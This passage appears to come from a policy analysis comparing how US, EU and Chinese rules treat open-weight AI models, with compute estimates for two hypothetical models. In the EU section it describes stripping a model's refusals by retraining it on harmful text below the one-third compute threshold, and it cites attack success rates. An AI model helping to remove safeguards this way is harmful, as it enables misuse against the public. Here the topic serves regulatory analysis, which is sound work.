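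The November 20 House report comes from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, and its recommendations aren't law. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to evaluate them systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

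Most of these proposals depend on where a model comes from. They would allow the small model into a sensitive system despite its poor refusals if it were American, but ban it if it were Chinese, even after its developer had repaired it. National origin is a poor substitute for a safety test, though it may be relevant to espionage or supply risks. CNAS (2026) notes that five CAISI reports found weaknesses in Chinese models, and calls the models' safeguards consistently weak. Those findings justify testing Chinese models closely, but Qwen3-VL's strong image results show that country of origin can't predict every score.

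The bill of materials is more useful for ordinary safety because it applies to the product someone has built. If a company knows that its customer service tool contains an altered copy of the small model, it can test that copy or replace it. Few other proposals address the loss of safeguards as models pass from one developer to the next.

### The European Union looks at training compute

EU duties for developers of general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can obtain access to models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the EU market before August 2025, including those of some older open-weight models,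 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses two levels of training compute, measured in floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). A model that took more than 10²³ operations and can generate language normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the EU presumes that it also poses "systemic risk", which means a risk from highly capable models that could affect the whole EU market. A common estimate of training compute is

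C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. If the small model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

which is above the lower level but far below the higher one. It would need over 200 trillion tokens to cross 10²⁵. If the large model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, it took 2.4 × 10²⁵ and falls in the systemic-risk group.

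The developer of the small model mainly has to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source license removes most of the documentation duties. The developer doesn't have to meet a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests that include images. Even under an open-source license, the large model's developer must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

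The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover models that refuse well until someone modifies them. A developer can contest the systemic-risk label by arguing that its model lacks the high capabilities behind it, but not by pointing to safeguards, because the model still poses risks that the developer has to manage (European Commission, 2025). The large model's 5% attack success rate therefore wouldn't exempt it from the duties that come with the label. This is a better approach to open weights than one based on default refusals.

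The guidelines are weaker on people who modify a model, who generally become responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model, that limit is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, about as much harmful text as *Deep Ignorance* used, would take around 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one forty-thousandth of the limit. The threshold spares ordinary developers paperwork when they fine-tune a model, but it also means that someone can remove the safeguards and share the result without taking on the original developer's duties. Other laws may still apply.

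A recall is less effective once a model's weights are public. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer of a closed model can switch off access, but a recall of open weights could stop only official downloads and European hosting, not the use of copies already on people's computers. The EU's strongest protection is therefore to find the danger before release. The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models to assess their capabilities and limitations (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*).

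### When an open license isn't open source

The EU's open-source exemption covers a model only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and share it without paying, so publishing the weights isn't enough. According to the European Commission, a license doesn't qualify if, for example, it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate license. By that standard, the Chinese licenses that require some large businesses to negotiate their own agreements probably don't qualify.

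An open-source license can still include safety terms. A developer may verify users as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, and may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The large model's developer could forbid its use in weapons work, but the exemption still wouldn't apply because the model poses systemic risk. The developer would have a legal claim against a company that broke this term, but an anonymous attacker could ignore it.

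Meta has gone further with the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models. Its terms don't grant usage rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans can use products that contain the models. Muse Spark Open has its own license, so the Llama exclusion doesn't automatically carry over. A European company should check the new license's regional terms and the limits on commercial use that Meta has described before building on the model.

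A regional ban does little for safety because someone planning harm can download the model from another source, while a law-abiding European hospital can't run it on its own computers. The ban also treats the two example models identically, even though one needs better refusals and the other may be too dangerous to release.

### China backs open release

China's government supports open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee says the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

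If China restricted exports of advanced models but exempted any whose weights were already public, that easy route to release would seem reasonable for a small model. For a large one, the exemption would remove controls just when the release could no longer be reversed. A license review before the first release could still catch a dangerous model, but only if officials tested what the model could do after being modified.

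China's domestic rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of biology or hacking, according to Stanford's Graham Webster, quoted in The Next Web. A developer could therefore work hard to make the small model avoid forbidden political topics without teaching it to recognise the neighbour's front door. The large model could pass the same political checks with its hacking knowledge intact.
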